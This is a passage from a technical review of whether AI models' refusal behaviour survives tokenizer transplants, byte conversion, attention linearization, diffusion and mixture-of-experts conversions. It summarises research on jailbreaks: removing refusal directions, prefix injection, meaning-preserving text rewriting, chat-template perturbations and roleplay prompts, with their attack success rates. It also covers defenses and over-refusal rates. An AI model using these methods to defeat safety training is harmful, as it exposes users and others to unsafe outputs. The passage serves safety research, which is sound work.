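$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \left[ f\!\left(p_T(c)^{1/\tau} \,\|\, p_S(c)^{1/\tau}\right) + f\!\left(1 - p_T(c)^{1/\tau} \,\|\, 1 - p_S(c)^{1/\tau}\right) \right], \qquad f(p \,\|\, q) = p \log \frac{p}{q}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much weight long or improbable stretches receive. At $\tau = 1$, the word in the example contributes $0.3 \log(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 \log(0.7/0.8)$, or about 0.028. This contribution falls to zero once the student also gives the word a probability of 0.3.

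The second term in the loss lumps together everything the model could have written instead, because the number of possible stretches of text is infinite. The student therefore learns what probability the teacher assigns to the text in the training set, but not which alternatives the teacher makes more likely. If the training set contains no harmful requests, the loss never directly compares the two models' responses to one. In the retokenization experiments with OLMo-2, training on harmless prompts alone did little to restore refusal.

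Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, avoid the problem of aligning tokens by comparing bytes, the units in which computers store text. A text has the same bytes whatever the tokenizer. They convert the teacher's token probabilities into probabilities for each next byte by adding up the probabilities of the token sequences that could have produced the text so far. An exact sum would take a lot of computation, so they keep only the most probable sequences. They also add a small output layer to the student that predicts up to ten bytes at each position. They train the student to match the teacher's byte probabilities and to predict the next token as usual. Afterwards, they remove the extra layer and keep the student's normal token output.

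### Instruction following can collapse while knowledge survives

Singh and colleagues moved the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2's tokenizer and compared several ways of training it afterwards. One method, MinED, pairs each token in the student's vocabulary with the teacher's most similarly spelled token and compares their probabilities. The table shows scores on IFEval (following instructions) and MMLU (general knowledge).

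| Training after the transplant | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no transplant | 66.31 | 60.50 |
| Next-token prediction alone | 26.74 | 57.11 |
| Byte-level distillation | 30.58 | 58.29 |
| MinED | 62.83 | 58.20 |
| ALM with next-token prediction | 58.51 | 58.86 |

The four transplanted models in the table are within two points of each other on MMLU but up to 36 points apart on IFEval. Byte-level distillation did slightly better than MinED on MMLU but scored less than half as high on IFEval. Singh and colleagues conclude that their byte-level objective doesn't preserve enough of the structured output that instruction following requires. Next-token prediction alone scored even lower, so the byte-level objective probably failed to prevent the loss rather than causing it.

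*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* reports a much better outcome for the same transplant, using the same model and collection of training conversations. IFEval was 76.6 before the transplant and 76.3 after ALM training. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because they differ by ten points even for the untouched model. But the drop from next-token prediction alone also differs, at 40 points in one paper and 11 in the other. The tokenizers were the same in both, so the difference must come from details of the training or the scoring.

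The results for Google's Gemma 2 2B were less encouraging. Of the five training methods in the ALM paper, ALM gave the best average over seven benchmarks but the worst score on IFEval, which tests instruction following (53.2, against 62.5 for the original model). Some settings also changed IFEval scores substantially while barely affecting MMLU, a test of knowledge, so a developer who tuned the transplant on MMLU would have had no reason to notice. In shorter runs, lowering the temperature from 100 to 5 raised IFEval from 55.5 to 60.7, while MMLU went from 53.8 to 53.7. Another setting corrects for what token boundaries reveal about the next letter. For example, a token that ends at "Worl" suggests that the next letter is not "d", since the tokenizer would otherwise have used "World". Without this correction, IFEval fell from 58.0 to 46.7 and MMLU stayed at 53.6.

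### Converting a model to bytes

The most drastic transplant replaces the vocabulary with the 256 possible byte values. This removes the need for a learned vocabulary, but it splits a typical token into about four bytes, so the model's layers process much longer sequences of much less meaningful units.

A direct conversion damages both knowledge and instruction following. When Singh and colleagues converted Llama 3.2 3B, every training method left it below 40 on MMLU and below 32 on IFEval. ALM did better in its own paper, where the converted model's MMLU score fell from 62.4 to 55.9, but its IFEval score fell further, from 76.6 to 49.2. Next-token prediction alone scored lower than ALM on MMLU, at 51.5, but higher on IFEval, at 60.8, so the method that kept more knowledge again kept less of the trained behavior.

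Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, reduce the damage by letting the original layers keep working on units about the size of the old tokens. They started from Olmo 3 7B, which belongs to the same family as OLMo-2. A small network processes the bytes, and another groups them into patches. The patches then pass through Olmo's original layers, and a further small network turns the results back into bytes. The conversion has two stages:

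1. With Olmo's layers frozen, they train the new networks to imitate the old tokenizer and embeddings. The patches should end where the old tokens ended, and the patch vectors should give the same result as the old embeddings after passing through Olmo's first four layers. The output should also assign each patch the same probability as the original model. This stage uses 9.8 billion tokens of text.
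2. They train the whole model on another 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining budget.

The resulting model, Bolmo 7B, scored 65.5 on multiple-choice science and technology questions and 48.9 on mathematics, compared with 66.3 and 55.3 for Olmo 3. To see whether the change to bytes caused these losses, Minixhofer and colleagues also trained an unconverted Olmo 3 on the same data for the same number of tokens. Its mathematics score fell to 49.8, so most of the loss in mathematics came from the additional training. A study of refusal would need the same control, because additional training can affect refusal even when the tokenizer stays the same.

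### Adding post-training back

Minixhofer and colleagues converted a base model, so Bolmo had never learned to follow instructions well. Instead of post-training it, they borrowed the changes that post-training had made to Olmo 3. They took a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's weights from its weights, and added the difference to the corresponding layers of Bolmo:

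$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Bolmo}} + (\theta_{\text{post-trained}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This operation, called task arithmetic, needs no training. It raised Bolmo's IFEval score from 31.1 to 67.4, while the post-trained Olmo 3 scored 66.9.

The merge works only if the post-trained inner layers can work with input and output networks that still fit the base model. Minixhofer and colleagues call this condition embedding resettability. The mismatch arises because post-training also changes a model's embeddings, and Bolmo has no matching embedding matrices to which the developer could add that change.

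A developer can check this before converting a model by putting the base model's embeddings back into the post-trained model and seeing whether it still works. Minixhofer and colleagues did this for a range of models, measuring how well each one predicted example conversations. Many lost little accuracy, and the Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning lost almost none. Larger models tended to lose less, though the trend was weak, and some models did noticeably worse with the old embeddings. A developer could run the same check with harmful requests. If the model still refuses them with the base model's embeddings, its refusals don't depend on changes that post-training made to the embeddings.

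Some evidence suggests that task arithmetic could restore refusal after a tokenizer transplant. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) examined which weights carry refusal from a safety-trained model to its base version, and found that they were mostly MLP weights, particularly those in the middle layers. A tokenizer transplant leaves those weights in place, so task arithmetic can still add changes to them. But adding more of the safety-trained blocks did not always increase refusal, and some selections worked better than all the MLP weights together, so a developer can't assume that adding the full weight difference will fully restore refusal. The evidence is also indirect, because both models in each pair used the same tokenizer.

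Refusal also depends on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their base versions and found that their predictions differed most over the first few tokens of an answer, which form openings such as "I cannot". Even a base model looks much safer when forced to begin this way. A transplant between two ordinary vocabularies will probably keep the tokens for such common words. A model converted to bytes has to produce the opening one byte at a time, and the first letter, "I", can also begin "I'd be happy to help".

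### No study in this group measured refusal

Singh and colleagues, the ALM paper and the Bolmo paper report no refusal rates, over-refusal rates or attack success rates. Their closest measure is IFEval, which rewards compliance with instructions that might specify an answer's length or format. It is a poor substitute because a model that obeyed every request, including harmful ones, would lose no points.

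A low IFEval score after a transplant is still a warning, because it means the transplant damaged some trained behavior. A high score, such as the 76.3 after ALM training, shows that trained behavior can survive a new vocabulary, but not that refusal survived.

### When a model learns a new form of text after safety training

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured both refusal and ability in models that had learned to handle an unfamiliar form of text. They rewrote text with a fixed, reversible rule that kept its meaning but made it look unlike normal language. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on the rewritten text for 4,000 steps, then tested it on both ordinary and rewritten text, using 100 items from each benchmark. They converted the answers to rewritten prompts back to ordinary text before scoring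 them.

The table shows results, in percent, from a version of the experiment whose training data contained no harmful examples. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions. The last row is the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Test | Before fine-tuning, ordinary text | After fine-tuning, ordinary text | After fine-tuning, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.7 | 42.3 | 41.7 |
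| ARC-Challenge | 84.3 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.7 | 67.0 | 64.3 |
| Unsafe answers | 0.0 | 1.7 | 40.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored zero on every rewritten benchmark. Afterwards it did about as well on rewritten text as on ordinary text, but it gave unsafe answers to 40.3 percent of the rewritten harmful requests. Its knowledge and reasoning transferred to the new form of text much more reliably than its refusals did.

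Harmful training examples widened the gap. At the highest proportion that Li and colleagues tried, the rate of unsafe answers was 5.3 percent on ordinary text and 79.7 percent on rewritten text. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned with some harmful examples, the rate was 13.3 percent on ordinary text and 74.3 percent on rewritten text. The gap also appeared when models learned the rule from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. The rate rose from 2.3 to 43.0 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 0.0 to 12.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, both now older models.

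Other trained behavior weakened as well. On rewritten text, Gemini 3 Flash sided with a user's mistaken view in 68.7 percent of cases, up from 52.0 percent. It also relied on a stereotype in 15.7 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 2.0 percent.

Not every model fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 75.0 on ordinary text to 4.7 on rewritten text, so ability doesn't always carry over either. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to about 80 percent of harmful requests in both forms, which left little room for a gap between the two.

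Li and colleagues didn't change any tokenizer, so their results are indirect evidence about transplants. They are most relevant to a transplant followed by next-token prediction on harmless text, because that model also learns to handle familiar content in a new form after its safety training. Their rewriting was probably more disruptive than most new tokenizers, since it altered even the most common words. They also didn't use self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate its earlier behavior.

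A transplant could be worse in another respect, because the model would receive every request through its new tokenizer. If refusal failed to carry over, ordinary users would encounter the failure too. By contrast, the Llama-3 model fine-tuned without harmful examples gave unsafe answers to only 1.7 percent of harmful requests in ordinary text, so a test in ordinary text would have missed nearly all of its failures. The developer of a transplanted model could find the failure with a standard refusal test.

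A developer could also teach the model both forms before any safety training. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models pretrained on about 90 percent compressed text, such as ordinary tokens, and 10 percent raw bytes, then run on bytes alone. At 14 billion parameters, a model trained this way solved 30.5 percent of the problems on a programming benchmark, compared with 29.3 percent for a model that used tokens throughout. At half a billion parameters, the model trained on the mixture solved 12.2 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for the token model. These results are only about programming, but the approach could help with refusal because safety training would start from a model that already relates the two forms.

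### Refusal and the chat template

A new tokenizer usually comes with its own special tokens, including the markers used in the chat template. If the developer adopts them, the template changes too. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) found that even a trivial change to the template can make safety-trained models answer harmful requests.

Developers train each chat model with its own template, which they often document badly. Only four of the eight open models in that study had papers describing the template used in fine-tuning. Someone who transplants a tokenizer into another developer's model may therefore not know exactly which format the model's refusals depend on. Replacing the template's markers also removes the positions where existing tools read the refusal direction.

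Special tokens can affect more than refusal. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* includes a comparison between keeping a model's old special tokens and replacing them with those of the new tokenizer:

| Transplant | Special tokens | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2's tokenizer | Kept | 76.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 2's tokenizer | Replaced | 74.0 | 60.1 |
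| Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2's tokenizer | Kept | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B to Qwen 2's tokenizer | Replaced | 53.1 | 39.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3's tokenizer | Kept | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3's tokenizer | Replaced | 48.5 | 53.7 |

Replacing Gemma's special tokens with Qwen 2's lowered its MMLU score by 14 points. The paper attributes this to Qwen 2's lack of a special token at the start of every text. Gemma and Llama use one, and models that have such a token often direct much of their attention to it. A transplanted model therefore has to learn to distribute its attention differently, and Llama adapted much better than Gemma. With Llama 3's special tokens instead, Gemma's MMLU score didn't change, but its IFEval score fell by about five points. Replacing special tokens can harm either knowledge or trained behavior, and a test of one may not reveal damage to the other.

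The main experiments in the ALM paper keep the old special tokens, which makes the software somewhat more complicated. Keeping them is also safer for refusal, because prompts still contain the markers used in safety training. A developer who needs the new markers could give each one the embedding of the old marker with the same role. The new template might still arrange them differently, so the developer should run the refusal tests with the exact template that users will get.

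## Does refusal survive a change in how the model moves information between positions?

Replacing a model's token mixer changes its layers, whereas a tokenizer transplant changes the vectors those layers receive. A developer who replaces the mixer can still keep the MLPs, where *Localizing Safety Alignment* found most of the weights that carry refusal. Researchers have good evidence that models with very different token mixers represent refusal in similar ways, but hardly anyone seems to have checked whether a finished model still refuses after a developer converts it from one mixer to another.

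### From attention to a fixed-size memory

Attention keeps a record of every earlier position. At each position $t$, the layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, all vectors of length $d$. In the notation of Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, the output is an average of the values so far, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

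$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t^{\mathsf T} k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^{\mathsf T} k_j/\sqrt{d})}\, v_i.$$

This record grows with the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that one such layer needs 512 MiB of memory for a text of 32,000 tokens, while the fixed-size alternative they adopted needs about 1 MiB.

A state-space scan replaces the record with a state $h_t$ whose size never changes. Falcon-Mamba, a model with no attention at all, updates its state and computes its output by

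$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t, \qquad \text{where } a_t = e^{\Delta_t A} \text{ and } b_t = \Delta_t B_t.$$

$A$ and $D$ stay fixed after training, while the model computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input $x_t$. The step size $\Delta_t$ controls how much of the previous state carries over and how much of the current input enters the new state.

Linear attention also has a fixed-size state, in this case a matrix that stores values under their keys. The simplest version only adds to it, by $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\mathsf T}$, and computes its output as $S_t q_t$. Gated DeltaNet, which several recent models use, erases before it writes:

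$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\mathsf T}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\mathsf T}.$$

When the key has length one and both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are close to 1, the new value replaces whatever the state held under that key. A lower $\alpha_t$ makes everything in the state fade.

RWKV-6 uses token-shift recurrence. It blends each position's vector with the previous one, $\bar{x}_t = x_t + \mu_t \odot (x_{t-1} - x_t)$, and computes keys and values from the blend. It then adds their outer product to a decaying state, which in simplified form is $S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w_t) + v_t k_t^{\mathsf T}$.

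In a hybrid model, the Mix term in the residual-stream update $\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \mathrm{Mix}^{(l)}(x_{1:t})$ is attention in some layers and a recurrence in the others. Olmo Hybrid, for example, repeats a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer.

### Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether a refusal direction from a transformer also controls refusal in models that move information between positions differently. Their main target was Falcon-Mamba-7B, but they also tested the newer Falcon3-Mamba-7B, RWKV-6-World-7B and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers. They took the refusal directions mainly from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

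Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the direction needs translating first:

1. They give both models the same harmful and harmless prompts and record the activations. After standardizing each dimension, they put the source model's activations in the columns of a matrix $X_s$ and the target's in $X_t$.
2. They find the rotation that brings the two sets closest together, a calculation known as orthogonal Procrustes:

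$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\mathsf T}R = I} \|RX_s - X_t\|_F = UV^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T} = X_t X_s^{\mathsf T}.$$

3. They compute the refusal direction in the source model and apply $R$ to it.
4. They remove the resulting direction from the target's activations, give the target harmful requests, and have Llama Guard count the unsafe answers.

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$ is the singular value decomposition. Dropping the scaling factors in $\Sigma$ leaves a map that rotates the source's space without stretching it. As a control, Bosco and Srinivasan also removed a random direction perpendicular to the target's own refusal direction.

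| Target, and where they removed the direction | Source | Attack success before | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
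| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised attack success to 41.5 percent, and removing the direction transported from Llama raised it about as much. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction alone produced more than half of the rise. The gap between the transported and random directions in RWKV-6 also depends on the judge. A keyword check gave 28.3 percent for the transported direction and 0.7 percent for the random one, because it counted answers that apologized and then complied as refusals. The effect at Zamba2's attention output is too small to rule out chance.

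Bosco and Srinivasan also tested the reverse transfer, from Falcon-Mamba into transformers, but their usable results came from a more flexible linear map. With that map, attack success on Llama rose from 2.5 to 79.0 percent, compared with 8.0 percent for a random direction. With the rigid rotation, the judge called 92.5 percent of Mistral's answers unsafe, but only 3.0 percent of those answers were coherent, so Bosco and Srinivasan set that result aside.

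They argue that the two models must share a representation because a rotation, unlike a flexible map, can't manufacture the target's refusal direction. This argument is weaker than it looks, because any direction can be rotated onto any other. They fitted their rotation on prompts that were harmful for both models or harmless for both, which already pushes it to align the two refusal directions. In Falcon-Mamba, the transported and native directions had a cosine similarity of 0.998, so removing one was nearly the same operation as removing the other, and the matching results are unsurprising. Without standardization, the similarity was only 0.68 for the direction transported from Llama and 0.35 for the one from Mistral, and removing them had little effect.

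In a separate, more informative test, Bosco and Srinivasan left out one of eight categories of XSTest prompts at a time and fitted everything on the other seven. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. On the categories left out, a probe trained on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba averaged 0.95, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. On discrimination, the hardest category, the rotated probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78. The alignment therefore extends to kinds of harm it was not fitted on, though some categories may be hard for any model.

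Such a translation can save some labeling work. With a few labeled prompts from the target model and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the transported direction caught 74.2 percent of harmful prompts from a new category, compared with 62.8 percent for a direction fitted on the same labels. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts resembled the labeled ones.

### None of these models came from another

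Bosco and Srinivasan write that refusal "survives" the shift from attention to a state-space scan, but this is true only in the sense that the method works again. Different developers built Llama, Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 and trained each one separately to refuse. The models' similar representations probably owe a lot to similar text and safety training. They don't show whether refusal would persist in a Llama model whose attention layers were converted to state-space layers.

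Refusal depends heavily on safety training, as one of their own tests shows. A probe of the internal activations of Codestral-Mamba, a programming model with a state-space scan, separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the model rarely refuses anything, and amplifying its refusal direction never produced a coherent refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) similarly finds that harmfulness is already readable in transformer base models, and that post-training doesn't consistently make it more readable. So a probe that detects harmfulness in a converted model is also poor evidence that the model will refuse.

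### Reading the direction before the layers add up

Where one estimates the refusal direction matters more than where one applies it. Each token mixer computes an output, which the model then adds to the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan estimated the direction before and after this addition in two models, and pushed the activations toward refusal equally hard in each condition. The table shows attack success afterwards.

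| Where they estimated the direction | Where they added it | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100.0% | 48.0% |

The first two rows are statistically indistinguishable for each model. The direction from the residual stream mostly garbled the text, and the judge tends to count garbled text as unsafe.

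A likely reason is that the residual stream holds the sum of everything earlier layers wrote, so the difference between harmful and harmless prompts also picks up other features. Attacks that assign the model a character provide some evidence for this. In Mistral's residual stream, the direction for the character had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the refusal direction, while at the attention output the two were nearly unrelated (−0.11). Amplifying refusal and suppressing the character together at the attention output cut the success rate of one strong such attack from 97.0 to 5.0 percent. With the same combination applied in the residual stream, the success rate was 100.0 percent.

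A refusal direction doesn't always have to be read from the fresh output. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the residual stream and controlled refusal in 13 models. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that a residual direction can work if the push is weak. On Llama, a push equal to 5 percent of the residual stream's typical length lowered attack success from 27.5 to 7.5 percent, and every answer was coherent. At 10 percent, more than a quarter of the answers were incoherent. In RWKV-6, however, even a push four times the typical length had no effect.

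A useful site can lie outside the token mixer. In Mistral, a direction from the MLP outputs lowered attack success from 100.0 percent to zero. A site can also carry a readable harm signal yet have little effect on refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, a probe on the step size $\Delta_t$ separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, but replacing the step size with a constant left the refusal rate about the same.

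### A defense that ties with a simpler one

Bosco and Srinivasan used the refusal direction in a defense. A linear probe scores each prompt once, and if the prompt looks harmful, the software amplifies the direction throughout the answer. The defense cut the success rate of prefix injection, which tells the model how to begin its answer, from 98.0 to 5.0 percent on Falcon-Mamba, from 98.0 to 14.0 percent on Mistral and from 47.5 to 27.5 percent on RWKV-6. Roleplay attacks on Falcon-Mamba still worked 30.0 percent of the time, down from 81.5 percent.

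Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that steering gains nothing over returning a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires. In a direct comparison, both methods stopped every attack. On a set of difficult harmless prompts, steering refused 46.3 percent and the fixed rule 47.5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the undefended model. They present the defense as a test of whether the direction controls refusal, and it serves that purpose.

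The paper reports other limits. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each have only one safety-trained version, so the researchers couldn't replicate those results. They also had to choose the layers and the strength of the push for each model. The "Do Anything Now" roleplay prompt made the probe on RWKV-6 miss every harmful request, and the probe at Zamba2's Mamba output flagged every harmless request inside a jailbreak template. Human raters checked answers only from Falcon-Mamba, and agreed with the automated judge on 94.8 percent of them.

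### Converting a trained transformer

Attention linearization replaces most of a trained transformer's attention layers with linear attention, which is much cheaper than pretraining a hybrid. Raje and colleagues did this to two models with 36 layers each, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. They kept every fourth attention layer and put Gated DeltaNet in the other 27. The embeddings, MLPs and output matrix came over from the original model. Training then had three stages:

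1. They train only the new layers, so that each one's output matches that of the attention layer it replaced.
2. They train the whole model to match the original's next-token probabilities on a fixed collection of web text, code and mathematics.
3. The converted model, $p_\theta$, writes its own answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The original, $p_T$, scores every token, and training reduces the difference:

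$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the length of the answer. They added the third stage. Without it, a small error changes the fixed-size state, which affects every later token, and long answers can collapse into repetition.

After 3 billion tokens of training, the two models kept 87 to 94 percent of the originals' performance on commonsense reasoning, 83 to 93 percent on mathematical reasoning, and all of it on retrieval from long texts. They averaged 67.6 and 72.2 percent on the mathematics tests, compared with 21.6 percent for the best earlier method. Sophisticated trained abilities can therefore survive the loss of three quarters of the attention layers, but these results are not evidence about whether refusal does.

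*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), which presents another conversion method, warns that conversion on pretraining-style text may weaken the instruction following and alignment gained in post-training. It calls this "a common shortcoming of all existing distillation methods" for making hybrids, and leaves open how to recover what is lost. The warning does not include a refusal rate, and there seems to be no published measurement of refusal before and after linearization.

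Evidence from transformers is mixed on whether refusal would survive linearization. Refusal depends heavily on the MLPs, which linearization keeps. But *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* describes a pathway in which attention supplies the information that a request is harmful and the MLPs turn it into a refusal. Linearization replaces the attention, so the intact MLPs might receive too weak a signal to produce a refusal, as they seemed to in the retokenization experiments.

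Refusal is probably more likely to fail in long conversations than on short requests. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) found that a converted model with a single remaining attention layer stays close to the original on commonsense questions but needs more attention layers to recall information from long texts. Such a model might refuse a one-line harmful request yet lose track of a safety instruction from 20,000 tokens earlier, which a standard refusal benchmark wouldn't detect.

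One remedy would be to add harmful requests to the prompts in the third training stage, so that the converted model learns directly from the original model's refusals. Raje and colleagues drew these prompts from mathematics problems, general instructions and retrieval tasks. Wolf and colleagues' consistency training worked in much the same way, and it restored refusal only when the prompts included harmful ones.

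### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model still uses attention, but every position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. It starts with an answer that is all blanks. At each denoising step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of these predictions and repeats the process, so it may fill in the middle of a sentence before the beginning.

Developers can make such a model from an ordinary one, usually by changing the training objective, the attention pattern and the way the model generates text. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) also trains the new model to keep its internal activations close to those of the original, which might help preserve refusal. As with linearization, nobody seems to have tested safety before and after the conversion.

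The closest case is Dream-7B, a diffusion language model whose developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. LLaDA-8B, the other well-known open diffusion model, was trained by diffusion from the start. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection. The base version of Dream gave unsafe answers to 66.5 percent of them and the instruction-tuned version to 1.9 percent. LLaDA's rates were 86.3 and 1.3 percent. Post-training after a conversion can evidently produce a model that refuses plain harmful requests. But Dream's developers converted a base model, which had little tendency to refuse in the first place, so these results don't show whether refusal survives conversion.

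In both models, refusal is determined early, with words such as "sorry" appearing mostly in the first 8 percent of denoising steps and near the start of the answer. When Wang and colleagues fixed a compliant phrase ("Sure, here are the following steps:") at the start of the answer before generation, LLaDA's unsafe rate rose from 1.3 to 93.9 percent. Ordinary models have a similar weakness, but in a diffusion model, someone who controls generation can also plant the phrase in the middle of the answer. Placing it three quarters of the way through still raised LLaDA's unsafe rate to 29.7 percent, but raised Dream's to only 5.1 percent.

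Refusal words also appeared among LLaDA's candidates in 98 percent of the cases where it gave an unsafe answer, but it committed to one in only 4.1 percent of them, because the refusal signal faded or other words displaced it. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the generation rule so that the model commits to a refusal word once that word has persisted for several steps. This lowered attack success on both models without further training.

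The standard refusal-direction method also works on masked diffusion language models. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) removed the direction from LLaDA, which then refused none of 100 harmful requests, down from 97. Because attention runs both ways, they could also read a usable direction at the markers before the request, which in an ordinary model can't contain any information about what follows.

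They then copied LLaDA's direction into Llama-3-8B, where it had no measurable effect, and concluded that refusal representations depend on the architecture. This doesn't follow, because they copied the vector without any rotation or other map between the two models, and such a copy would probably fail between two separately trained transformers as well. Bosco and Srinivasan found a cosine similarity of about 0.01 between raw directions from different models.

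### Architecture or training?

Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a hybrid that combines Gated DeltaNet with attention, ranked among the three safest of 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested models from 13 families on five collections of harmful prompts, including 56 jailbreak techniques. They also added text that imitates a model's compliant reasoning, either after the user's request or at the start of the model's answer, and ranked each model by its worst result on each collection. GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest attack success rates.

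Its architecture probably doesn't explain its high rank. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct comes from the same base model and has the same layers, but it did much worse and ranked behind conventional transformers such as Gemma 3 27B. The two models differ in post-training and in whether they reason at length before answering. Li and colleagues also conclude that reasoning, training data and training methods matter more than architecture, though they add that the safety work behind different model families isn't comparable.

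Changes in training can greatly affect safety even when the architecture stays fixed. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through its training stages. On one benchmark, the share of unsafe answers was 39.0 percent for the base model, 3.0 percent after instruction fine-tuning and 3.9 percent for the final instruction model. The final reasoning model, which was trained on a separate branch, gave 7.6 percent unsafe answers. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B on another model's reasoning raised the attack success rate on one test from 7.9 to 58.6 percent. This second result is relevant to conversions because they also rely on distillation, although a converted model normally imitates its own original.

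When developers train a transformer and a hybrid in similar ways, the safety scores can be close. IBM released its 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 model both as a conventional transformer with 40 attention layers and as a hybrid with 4 attention layers and 36 state-space layers. IBM trained both on the same 22 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *IBM's Granite 4.0 family of hybrid models uses much less memory*. On the safety benchmarks in IBM's model card, the transformer scored 97.06 on SALAD-Bench and 86.05 on AttaQ, and the hybrid scored 96.28 and 84.44. Their post-training may have differed, so even these small gaps may have nothing to do with the architecture.

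Olmo Hybrid would allow a better test. Merrill and colleagues trained it from scratch to match OLMo 3 7B as closely as possible, with Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of the layers, and then applied much of the same post-training. At the last stage they compared, the hybrid scored 4.5 points higher than OLMo 3 on MMLU, but 1.5 points lower on IFEval and 13.4 points lower on a set of competition mathematics problems. They write that they did not consider what the change of architecture means for safety. Anyone who runs the test will also need to turn on two particular software options, because the hybrid's scores dropped sharply without them, probably through rounding errors that build up in the recurrent state.

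Even if training explains most ordinary refusal rates, changing the mixer can introduce new weaknesses. *CLASP* (2026) deals with attacks that poison the hidden state of state-space layers, a vulnerability that pure transformers don't have.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The token mixer can stay the same. The three safest models in Li and colleagues' ranking have this design, but several large mixture-of-experts models did worse than the conventional Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 14B. Li and colleagues call the design's effect on safety unclear. Their comparison also doesn't directly test conversions, since it covers finished models with different training.

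A developer can convert a conventional model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying each MLP several times and adding a router. If the copies are identical and the router's weights add up to one, the new model initially computes exactly what the original did, so it refuses the same requests. Further training then puts refusal at risk because it makes the experts differ from each other by changing the MLP weights, on which refusal seems to depend most. Attention linearization leaves those weights unchanged at first.

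## What happens when an image or audio encoder is added or replaced?

A developer can add an image encoder to a chat model without changing its tokenizer, attention layers or MLPs. The combined model may still refuse harmful text requests on their own but answer them when they come with an image, even a blank one.

### How a picture reaches the language model

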